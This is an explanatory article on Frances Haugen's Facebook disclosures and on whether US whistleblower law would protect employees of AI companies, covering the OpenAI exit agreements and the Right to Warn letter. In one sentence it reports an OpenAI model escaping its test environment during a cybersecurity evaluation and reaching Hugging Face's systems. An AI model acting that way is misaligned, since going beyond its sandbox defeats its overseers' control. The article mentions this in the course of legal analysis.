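# Frances Haugen on whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies

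## How did Haugen blow the whistle on Facebook, and what protected her?

Frances Haugen is an American engineer and former Facebook product manager. In 2021 she became a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to the public or to someone able to act on it. She copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research and gave them to the US government and the press. She has since campaigned for more openness at technology companies. Drawing on her own case, she has also argued that employees of artificial intelligence companies need legal protection and money to speak out.

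Haugen spent most of her career on ranking algorithms, the software that decides which search results or posts a person sees first. In a 2023 WBUR interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, she said she started in search at Google. She later worked at Pinterest and Yelp. Facebook's recruiters wrote to her several times a year. In 2018 she told them, flippantly by her own account, that she would only come to work on misinformation, and they had such a job. She had been hurt by losing a close friend who had started to believe conspiracy theories he found online.

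Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation. Facebook relied on outside journalists to check popular stories, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, and her team was supposed to deal with false political stories in the places those journalists did not reach. Within a couple of months, she concluded that the team could not do this. Facebook treated a story as false only if an outside fact-checker had looked at it, so her team could not measure whether it was succeeding. She later moved to counter-espionage.

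### Copying the documents

Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the department that worked on risks to elections, weeks after the November 2020 election. Haugen said on the television programme 60 Minutes that this was when she stopped trusting the company to spend what safety required, according to CBS News' *Highlights from 60 Minutes' interview with the Facebook whistleblower*. Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal, had already approached her. She thought well of his coverage of Facebook in India, and she contacted him the day Facebook dissolved the department.

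*Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is a transcript of a public conversation in which the two recall what happened next. For months Haugen was hard to reach. She was working alongside former FBI agents, and friends in the security business had told her to assume that someone was watching all her devices. More than once she nearly gave up.

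Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico, where the warmth eased lingering pain from a serious illness, and then learned that Facebook did not let its staff live in a US territory. She decided to leave the company, which gave her about three weeks of access to its systems. Horwitz flew out and asked questions while she searched parts of those systems unrelated to her job, including a slideshow that Instagram's leaders had shown to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Every morning she expected to be caught. Horwitz recalled that he could not ask her to take any particular document, but he admitted that he was pushing her.

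Haugen told El País that she photographed her screen because she suspected that Facebook was monitoring her. She estimated in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026) that she copied at least half of the material in a couple of weeks. When she left in May 2021, she had about 22,000 pages.

### Turning social harm into a securities complaint

A mutual colleague pointed Haugen to Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help. Its founder, John Napier Tye, had been a State Department official who took his own concerns about government surveillance through official channels in 2014. Doing so cost him $13,000 in lawyers' fees, and he started the organisation in 2017 because he had seen how few options people in his position had. Most of its clients had come from government, and Haugen was one of the first from a company.

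Tye described Haugen's case in an interview, The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). He first advised her to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces the laws protecting investors. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to become the company's adversary. Tye argued that a filing would trigger the protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 against retaliation, which means firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing someone for whistleblowing. He also argued that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to take action against Facebook, and she agreed to file.

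The SEC polices listed companies that mislead their investors about something material, meaning something that would matter to their decision to buy or sell. It does not police what an algorithm does to teenagers, or to politics in Ethiopia, so Haugen's lawyers had to present those harms as matters on which Facebook had misled investors. They filed at least eight complaints in 2021, which CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* sets out by topic. Each compares what Facebook's executives told the public with what its researchers had found, and explains why investors would care.

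The hate speech complaint shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Zuckerberg had testified to Congress that Facebook removed some 94 percent of hate speech, but internal records put the share at 3 to 5 percent. Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files*, an analysis of the filings, cautioned that the figures are hard to compare because executives and researchers framed the matter differently. Facebook publicly reported how much of the hate speech it identified had been caught proactively, while the researchers estimated how much of all hate speech on the platform was removed.

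Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 50 of them, 47 of which its software found before anyone complained. The software found 94 percent of the messages Facebook removed, and Facebook removed 5 percent of the hateful messages users posted. Both figures are correct, but the SEC or a court would have to decide whether someone who heard only "94 percent" was misled. The answer depends a good deal on the exact words Zuckerberg and his colleagues used.

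Even a false statement breaks the law only if it is material. In the complaint about teenagers' mental health, the lawyers gave three reasons why it would be. Parents and teenagers who knew the truth might leave, and advertising revenue would go with them. Some shareholders would refuse to own the company on ethical grounds, and others would stay away for fear of new regulation. None of these reasons requires the SEC to hold any view about whether Instagram is good for children. (Facebook disputed the underlying claim anyway. A spokesperson for Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said that Instagram made it better rather than worse.)

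### Going public

Haugen at first wanted to remain anonymous. Tye thought that reasonable, but told her she could not also have a public voice on policy. In the conversation that Hendrix transcribed, she recalled her lawyers telling her it was "delusional" to think that Facebook would not expose her. The company could see which files she had opened, so it would identify her as soon as the Journal asked it for comment, and it could then choose how the world first heard of her. In August, she decided to reveal her identity.

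The Journal began publishing in September. Haugen revealed her name on 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Two more SEC complaints, about misinformation on climate change and COVID-19, followed in February 2022, according to The Hill's *Facebook whistleblower alleges company misled investors on climate, COVID-19 misinformation*.

By October 2021 Whistleblower Aid had spent well over $250,000 on legal fees, security, travel, media coaches and a team to redact the documents before they reached Congress. Tye said Haugen could not have afforded this on her own. Haugen later considered Whistleblower Aid critical for national security cases but not necessarily a good fit for hers, and said the process came "very close" to disaster. She had no media training until five days before she filmed 60 Minutes, and the programme published her SEC letters without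 her permission after getting them from a congressional source. She has said she feels rather guilty that other people now model their disclosures on hers.

### How far the law covered her

Like most employees of large technology companies, Haugen had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing a company's confidential information. Tye maintained that federal law prevents any employer from blocking communications with the SEC or Congress, and that her agreement with Facebook expressly said so. Tye's argument covered the documents she gave to the SEC and Congress, but not those she gave to a newspaper.

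Gregory Keating, who defends employers at the law firm Epstein Becker & Green, told the Journal that October that whistleblowers can face more legal risk when they disclose information to the press. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers also thought that going public could add to Haugen's legal risk. A Facebook representative had told the Senate that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to Congress, but had not said what it would do about her dealings with regulators and journalists.

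It was also unclear whether the protections covered someone who had already resigned, since retaliation usually means losing a job or being demoted. Tye conceded that this was "a good question". He expected courts to protect former employees, but the precedents he had in mind came from other statutes, such as the Civil Rights Act. He had told 60 Minutes that Dodd-Frank protected his client from lawsuits, but in The Markup he said he worried that Facebook might bring a frivolous claim, which could still be "very costly and devastating".

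Other warnings were overblown. Horwitz remembered people telling Haugen that she would go to jail, citing Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning. But those two had leaked government secrets. Haugen had no security clearance, and Facebook's slideshows were not classified.

Two years later, Haugen told WBUR that the retribution she had feared from Facebook had not come. Her case is hard to learn from, because no court ever had to decide whether the law covered a former employee who gave a newspaper the same documents she gave the SEC. Facebook may have held back for non-legal reasons that a less famous whistleblower could not count on. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, publicly promised to do "anything and everything" to stop retaliation against her, and a lawsuit at that moment would have been a public relations disaster.

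### Facebook's reply

Facebook's executives had started to answer before most people knew her name. Nick Clegg, then a vice president, gave an interview hours before the 60 Minutes broadcast, which CNN's *We need to admit reality, Facebook whistleblower says* (2021) describes. He argued that the company could not control everything its users posted and was doing well at reducing the bad. After the hearing Zuckerberg wrote that critics were painting a false picture, and asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would set up a leading research programme in the first place. (Haugen's retort, in 2023, was that Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had since fired a large part of those researchers.)

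The company's spokespeople also challenged her credibility as a witness. They said she had worked there for less than two years, had taken no part in top-level decisions, and had testified about subjects outside her own work.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Haugen told senators at least five times that she did not work on the matter in question: the deletion of children's data, parental consent for research, advertising revenue from teenagers, the sale of user data, and the approval of advertisements. She had not worked on Instagram either, the product at the centre of the hearing. She could also only guess at executives' motives. When asked why Zuckerberg had declined to remove a ranking signal that researchers linked to hate speech and misinformation, she offered a theory she and Horwitz had come up with, that staff bonuses depended on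 a metric that removing the signal would have hurt. She stressed that this was just their interpretation.

Still, the reply does little to weaken most of what she brought, which was evidence of what Facebook's staff had found. The survey figures on teenage girls came from the company's own researchers and would be the same whoever had photographed them. It works best against her account of *why* Facebook did things, and Haugen herself told the senators where her knowledge stopped.

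### What followed

Haugen told the Senate that she had come forward "at great personal risk". Her memoir describes how doing so hurt her personally and professionally, according to KQED's *Whistleblower Frances Haugen on Facebook's 'Social Reckoning'* (2026). She left the industry she had worked in for 15 years, but it does not seem to have shut her out. She told El País in 2026 that she had received corporate job offers but preferred her own projects, including Beyond the Screen, a nonprofit she founded to make social media more transparent. She added that anyone in a position to blow the whistle has probably gained enough experience to do something else. That may be less true of a junior employee than of Haugen, who was a product manager with a Harvard MBA.

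Haugen's effect on legislation is harder to determine. She has said that one of her proudest results is that Europe passed whistleblower laws. The European Union adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, two years before her disclosures, although most member states passed the national laws that put it into effect after them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and disclose their risks, became law in 2022, but the European Commission had proposed it before she went public. Her evidence may well have helped both the national laws and the Act to pass. At the end of 2022, Horwitz asked her whether she was disappointed that not much had happened in Washington. He did see a change among former employees. NDAs "lost" their hold on many of them, partly because reporters could now tell these employees that they had already seen their work.

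The courts acted more than Congress did. In a profile for El País, *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents*, Pascual (2026) credits Haugen's evidence with helping parents "connect the dots". Thousands of families sued, and in 2023 the attorneys general of 41 states sued Meta for harming children and failing to disclose the risks. In spring 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put minors at risk. In Los Angeles, Meta and Google's YouTube lost a case over fostering addiction among minors. Pascual's account of the aftermath mentions no SEC penalty, which is striking given how much the legal strategy relied on the SEC.

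How much Haugen contributed to this is debatable. The New Mexico case centered on child sexual exploitation, which was not the main subject of her testimony, and lawsuits of this size produce their own evidence. She expected many more documents to come out in the California litigation. Cadwalladr, writing in October 2026, after both verdicts, maintained that nobody had held Meta to account. Haugen was more hopeful about the courts than about the company. She told El País that Meta had hired many people to work on safety in the first two years after her disclosures, until Elon Musk fired much of Twitter's safety staff and the rest of the industry saw that he faced no consequences.

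## Would the laws Haugen relied on protect an employee of an AI company?

The laws Haugen relied on would protect an AI company's employee only in some cases. They protect people who report fraud, so they would help an employee who reasonably believed that the company had misled its investors and who told the right people. An employee could be left without protection if the company is private, if the danger breaks no law, or if the employee went to a newspaper. Listing the company on a stock market would solve only the first of these problems.

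Haugen does not seem to have said publicly how these laws would apply to AI companies. She has called for better laws to protect whistleblowers, according to the summary of an interview in GZERO Media's *Whistleblowers & how to activate a new era of digital accountability*. Applying her case to AI companies is therefore an inference, made mostly by lawyers and campaigners.

### Which companies Sarbanes-Oxley covers

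Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals, and its whistleblower protection mainly covers employees of listed companies. The Act's text, which the US workplace safety agency publishes as OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, bans retaliation by any company that has securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports to it. The ban also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts.

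The Act therefore applies to Google DeepMind, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet, and to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models. It now applies to Anthropic too, which went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It did not apply to OpenAI as an issuer of shares in 2024, because OpenAI was private. (The Act also binds a listed company's contractors, which might give an employee of a private AI developer an argument if the developer works for a listed company, though hardly a safe one.)

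The employee must reasonably believe that someone has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or has broken an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. She does not have to prove it. Wire fraud means using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property, whether or not they are shareholders. So an employee who believed that a listed AI company was lying to paying customers about safety might qualify.

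She must also tell a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a person at the company who supervises her or has the authority to investigate misconduct. If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. She can take the case to a federal court if the department has not reached a final decision after another 180 days. An employee who wins can get her job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

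### Why Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act has no such link to listed companies. In the text on GovInfo, its ban on retaliation begins with the words "No employer". The act also offers better terms, because a whistleblower can go straight to a federal court, usually has years rather than months to do so, and can recover double her lost pay.

Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower narrowly, as someone who provides information about a violation of the securities laws *to the SEC*. Paul Somers, who worked for the property company Digital Realty, had reported suspected violations only to senior management. He argued that Dodd-Frank still covered him because its ban on retaliation also mentions disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include reports to a supervisor.

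The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers in February 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) explains that the Court reasoned that courts must follow a statute's definition of a term, and that Congress had wanted to encourage people to tell the SEC what they knew. The passage Somers relied on still had a use, because it protects someone who reports to both the SEC and her boss and is then punished by her employer for telling her boss.

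The justices thought such cases might be common, since about 80 percent of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had first reported internally. But that also means many people could lack this protection if their employer retaliated before they reported to the SEC. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), its rules have required since 2020 that the report be in writing and come before the retaliation.

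Suppose an engineer at a private AI company tells her manager that the company is misleading its investors, and it fires her the next morning. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank, and probably none under Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank would have covered her if she had written to the SEC before she was fired. The main difference at a listed company is that Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her even if she had told only her manager.

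Dodd-Frank's protections can extend to employees of private AI companies, because private companies also sell shares and securities law forbids them to lie to the buyers. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* argued that neither Dodd-Frank nor Sarbanes-Oxley can protect these employees, which is broadly right only about Sarbanes-Oxley.

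The SEC has enforced this against at least one private technology start-up, NS8. An employee raised concerns that NS8 was overstating how many paying customers it had. The SEC alleged that the chief executive cut the employee's access to the company's systems to stop him from communicating with the agency, and then fired him in retaliation.

### Dangers that break no law

The NS8 employee reported conduct that securities law plainly forbids, but an employee who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to release may have no such violation to report. The Center for AI Policy made a stronger point when it noted that even employees of listed companies must link their safety concerns to securities violations.

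*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example. A company releases a model even though internal tests show that, with a little effort to get around the safeguards, the model can give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. An employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. Even California's general whistleblower statute, which is much broader than the federal securities laws, would not protect her unless the release broke a law or regulation.

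An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes a hypothetical employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because a warning about a model's possible behaviour usually does not accuse anyone of a specific offence.

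Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint themselves in the Right to Warn letter of June 2024. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, quote its central point: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". The DeepMind signatories matter here because their employer already belonged to a listed company. If listing were enough, they would have had much less reason to sign. (It is possible that some of them had a further problem. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the SEC notes that Dodd-Frank does not specify whether its ban on retaliation applies outside the United States.)

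Congress has passed broader whistleblower laws for other workers. Federal law protects railway employees who report hazardous safety or security conditions, and federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Employees of AI companies have less protection than either group, partly because Congress has tended to pass such laws one industry at a time.

Olesen (2026), in *Big Tech whistleblowing*, draws on Haugen's memoir, *The Power of One*, to argue more generally that society increasingly depends on insiders to reveal what technology companies' algorithms do. The opacity that makes insiders necessary also limits what they can achieve, and unclear legal definitions of wrongdoing make this worse. *Big Tech whistleblowing* contrasts the technology industry with oil, pharmaceuticals and tobacco. The contrast seems useful for AI as well, because an employee of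 a drug company can often point to a safety rule that her employer has broken, while an employee of an AI company may find that no such rule exists.

Haugen's lawyers got around this by arguing that Facebook had misled investors, a theory several other SEC whistleblowers had used in the preceding years, according to Whistleblower Network News. But the theory requires a misleading statement, so it would work less well against an AI company that said very little about its tests. An employee may therefore find it easier to report a company that makes detailed safety promises than one that makes none.

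### Telling a newspaper

Neither statute clearly protects employees who give documents to the press. Two auditors at the aircraft maker Boeing, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, claimed this protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman wrote for the court that the Act protects disclosures only to the three kinds of recipient it lists, and that "Leaks to the media are not protected." The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters.

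Ten years later, some lawyers still thought Haugen had an argument. David Colapinto, who represents whistleblowers, told the Associated Press that Sarbanes-Oxley should protect her conversations with reporters. He said its language was similar to that of environmental and nuclear safety laws, under which the Labor Department had long ago protected whistleblowers who spoke to the media. Arbel (2021), in *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?*, added that courts had not tested the question under Dodd-Frank. Colapinto's argument faces a problem in California because the auditors lost the Boeing case in the Ninth Circuit, where Stephen Kohn, of Colapinto's law firm, had argued on behalf of a whistleblowers' organisation.

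A company can also respond to a leak in ways other than firing someone. Lisa Banks, another whistleblower lawyer, told the Associated Press that Facebook could accuse Haugen of breaking her NDA, leaking trade secrets or defaming the company. Facebook never sued, but an AI company might be less reluctant to sue an unknown junior engineer. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, made this point in the title of its article *Frances Haugen is the exception, not the rule*.

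There are good reasons not to protect every leak. An employee who published details of a dangerous capability might help someone else reproduce it. LawAI also warns that if the law protected all disclosures about advanced models, a company could steal a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Federal law already offers a compromise for trade secrets. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press.

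### What other laws add

Employees of AI companies also have protections beyond the two securities statutes. California's Labor Code, which LawAI considers the most important existing law for these employees, bans retaliation against anyone who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. It covers employees of both private and listed companies, whether they report inside the company or to the government. In most states, courts have also ruled that employers may not fire people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. This rule often protects whistleblowing that improves public safety.

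The lawyers who represented the OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024 also thought federal law could do a good deal to protect AI company employees. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports their argument that the SEC's rules apply to all kinds of companies, whether private or listed on the New York Stock Exchange. They were right about the rule against impeding reports to the SEC, which binds any person or company. These laws sometimes work. The congressional watchdog GAO notes that government findings of retaliation have led employers to reinstate and compensate workers.

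There is a decent case that an employee in California who has seen her company break the law already has substantial protection. The case is much weaker for an employee elsewhere, or for one worried about a danger that is legal. Illinois protects employees in any industry who disclose, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. California's general statute does not, although the state has since passed SB 53, a narrower law for AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's "imperfect law" the strongest among the states.

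The public policy doctrine depends so heavily on the facts and the court that even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether it will protect an employee. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that AI employees have to rely on patchy state laws or try to fit their worries into securities law without knowing whether either will work, and that this uncertainty itself discourages them from speaking up. An employee has to decide whether to report before she knows if the law protects her, and a court may not settle that until years after she has lost her job.

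### One withheld test at three companies

Suppose an employee in California runs a safety test and finds that her company's product could cause serious harm. Her managers leave the result out of the published safety report. She objects, and the company fires her. How well the law protects her depends on whether this happens at Facebook in 2021, OpenAI in 2024 or Anthropic in December 2026, and on what the company told its investors.

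If the company told investors nothing about the product's safety, the employee is in a weak position at all three companies, because withholding a test result is not fraud in itself. She has an extra argument at Facebook and Anthropic, because SEC rules require listed companies to describe the main risks to their business, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers breaches of SEC rules. But she would need good reason to think the danger was serious enough to matter to investors. At Anthropic, SB 53 might also help her if the danger was catastrophic.

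Her position is much better if the company told investors that the product had passed all its safety tests. She can now report a suspected fraud, and the question becomes whom she told before the company fired her:

| Whom she told | Facebook, 2021 | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, after its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her manager | Sarbanes-Oxley | Neither statute | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| The SEC, in writing | Both statutes | Dodd-Frank | Both statutes |
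| Only a newspaper | Neither statute | Neither statute | Neither statute |

California's Labor Code would probably cover the conversation with her manager at OpenAI, since misleading investors is illegal. If she told both the SEC and a newspaper, as Haugen did, the company could say it fired her for the leak, not the report. A court would then have to decide the real reason.

Bullock and Arnold consider a similar case, in which a company finds that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, releases it with flimsy safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. They doubt that an employee who told the government would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. That seems too pessimistic if investors relied on the false statements and she took her evidence to the SEC. It is about right if she worked for a private company and told a cybersecurity agency, because she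 would then have to rely on state law.

A false statement to investors is also easier to find when the company is listed. A private company can make promises to investors in meetings and documents that a safety researcher never sees. A listed company has to publish annual reports, so she can compare them with her test results, much as Haugen's lawyers compared Zuckerberg's testimony with Facebook's research. A company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety, as Anthropic does, would find it hard to argue that investors would not have cared about those results.

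## What has Haugen said about secrecy at AI companies and the 2024 dispute at OpenAI?

Haugen has argued that AI makes insiders more important, because a few companies run the software in data centres that outsiders cannot inspect, and the people who understand it have often signed NDAs. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2024 dispute at OpenAI. The company had told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Journalists compared the OpenAI employees with Haugen, and a lawyer who had represented her later represented some of them.

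### Why AI would make insiders more important

Haugen made the argument in October 2023 at the National Press Club of Australia, where she spoke alongside Peter Greste, a journalist whom Egypt had imprisoned for his reporting. The club's listing, *Protecting Whistleblowers and Press Freedom in the Digital Era*, describes the event as being about whistleblowing and press freedom in general. OpenAI's exit agreements became public seven months later, so she was not responding to them.

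Haugen warned of an "era of opacity" as economies come to rely on software running in data centres, according to Seniors Discount Club's *Unsettling revelations from whistleblower Frances Haugen*, an article on an Australian website for older people. She said that with such systems, a "very small number of people can have civilisation-impacting levels of power". She cited Facebook, where few employees really understood the algorithms that shape what everyone sees in the news. She wanted laws that require transparency and protect whistleblowers, so that AI would not repeat the errors of social media.

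She also thought that transparency laws should come first. Wong reported in *Government urged to act on secrecy and misinformation* that, in her view, technology companies defeat other kinds of regulation by calling it censorship, but cannot easily say that about a law that only makes them disclose how their systems work.

Haugen's comparison of social media with cars helps to explain why she cares so much about access. *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says* (2024), a Wikiversity page, summarises an interview from that August in which she recalled the state of car safety in 1965, when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The American death rate per mile driven has since fallen to about a fifth of its 1965 level. She gave much of the credit to campaigners who used Nader's book to push for seat belts and air bags. Anyone can buy a car and crash it to test its safety, but outsiders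 cannot test Facebook's ranking system in the same way, and social media companies rarely give them the data.

AI companies fit this comparison only partly. Anyone can question a chatbot, and some developers publish their models for others to download and test. But outsiders cannot see an unreleased model, a test result that the company left out of its safety report, or a hole in its security. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told senators about a security hole that nobody could have discovered by using ChatGPT. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

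Saunders's testimony also suggests a limit to what AI insiders can reveal. Facebook's researchers had measured some of the harms that Haugen disclosed, but Saunders told the senators that no one knows how to ensure that AI systems able to do most human jobs will be safe. An employee who worries about such a system may therefore have no internal study to disclose.

Haugen applied her argument to AI companies more directly in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. GRC Report's *Frances Haugen Advocates for AI Whistleblowing*, a summary in a trade publication, paraphrases her as saying that often only employees under NDAs truly know how AI systems operate, and that this secrecy makes harmful systems more likely to go unchecked. The summary quotes her directly on award programmes, which pay whistleblowers a share of penalties, but not on NDAs. It is undated and does not mention OpenAI, so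 it is weak evidence of her view of the dispute there.

Her most recent statement on the subject may also be her boldest. In October 2026 the public radio station WFAE ran a segment headlined *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), and the full headline ends with "to rein in AI". The station chose that wording, but if it is accurate, she now puts more weight on whistleblowers than she did in Australia, where she wanted transparency laws first.

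### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

An NDA covers only confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids people to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. Suppose a former employee reads in a newspaper that her old company skipped a safety test. She could call this reckless without breaching an NDA, because the fact is already public, but she would breach a non-disparagement agreement.

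OpenAI pressed departing employees to accept both kinds of restriction. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, employees who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity (company shares or similar rights they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, and few outsiders knew because the people who signed could not talk about them.

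Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, and he resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was giving safety too little priority. On 11 May he explained in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company. He expected his refusal to cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Journalists later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he was "still not completely free to speak" because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

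The news site Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, according to Gazetteer SF, a local news site. He also said that he had not known about the terms and was embarrassed. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved the terms.

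OpenAI told current and former employees in a memo that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. More than 500 people may have signed these agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. Only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, although others may have been released without announcing it.

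Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but it didn't need to if the threat was enough to make people sign, and almost everyone apparently did. The threat may also have been unlawful. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo, argued that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to make someone sign. Kokotajlo would have had to risk most of his family's wealth to rely on that argument.

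Anthropic's standard severance agreements also included non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, responding to public discussion of these clauses, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce those that people had already signed. These were voluntary promises. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's reversal did not change the law that had let it propose its terms, and any other AI developer could write similar ones.

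### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published the Right to Warn letter. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four still at OpenAI. The signatories' reasoning was close to Haugen's. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees, they wrote, are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking.

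They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to withhold vested equity from people who voice it
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take their concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can raise concerns with the public as well, so long as trade secrets stay protected
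- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The first request would have ruled out OpenAI's exit terms. The last goes furthest, because it would sometimes excuse people for breaking an NDA. The signatories limited it by agreeing that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public.

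The signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. The promise would do little for employees if the company decided, but letting each employee decide would require the company to trust the judgement of everyone it has ever hired. An independent organisation could perhaps decide, but the signatories asked only that it receive concerns.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson also pointed to an anonymous hotline the company had opened that April. Google did not respond to journalists' requests for comment.

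### The complaint to the SEC

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements concerned whether former employees could criticise the company in public. In June, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about whether OpenAI's contracts also stopped people from talking to the government. The complaint became public on 13 July through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), after the newspaper obtained a letter about it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so it is unclear whether any of them had also signed the Right to Warn letter.

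Their lawyers asked the SEC to enforce Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. They objected that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards. Stephen Kohn, one of the lawyers, said the agreements also threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law. His firm argued that the agreements might also violate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the federal trade secrets law, according to Whistleblower Network News.

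The consent requirement looks like the most serious of these, since an employee would have to warn the company that she was about to report it. The waiver of awards works less directly, since she could still go to the SEC but with no prospect of money to make up for a lost career.

Haugen's own contract with Facebook seems to have been better in this respect. Her lawyer said it expressly allowed such reports. If the complainants described OpenAI's agreements accurately, an OpenAI employee who wanted to do what Haugen did would have been in a worse position than she was.

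Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her reply did not address the consent requirement. If a policy allows what a contract forbids, employees have to guess which one the company will follow. Later reforms also might not have satisfied the SEC. In 2015, in its first case over such terms, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to rewrite them.

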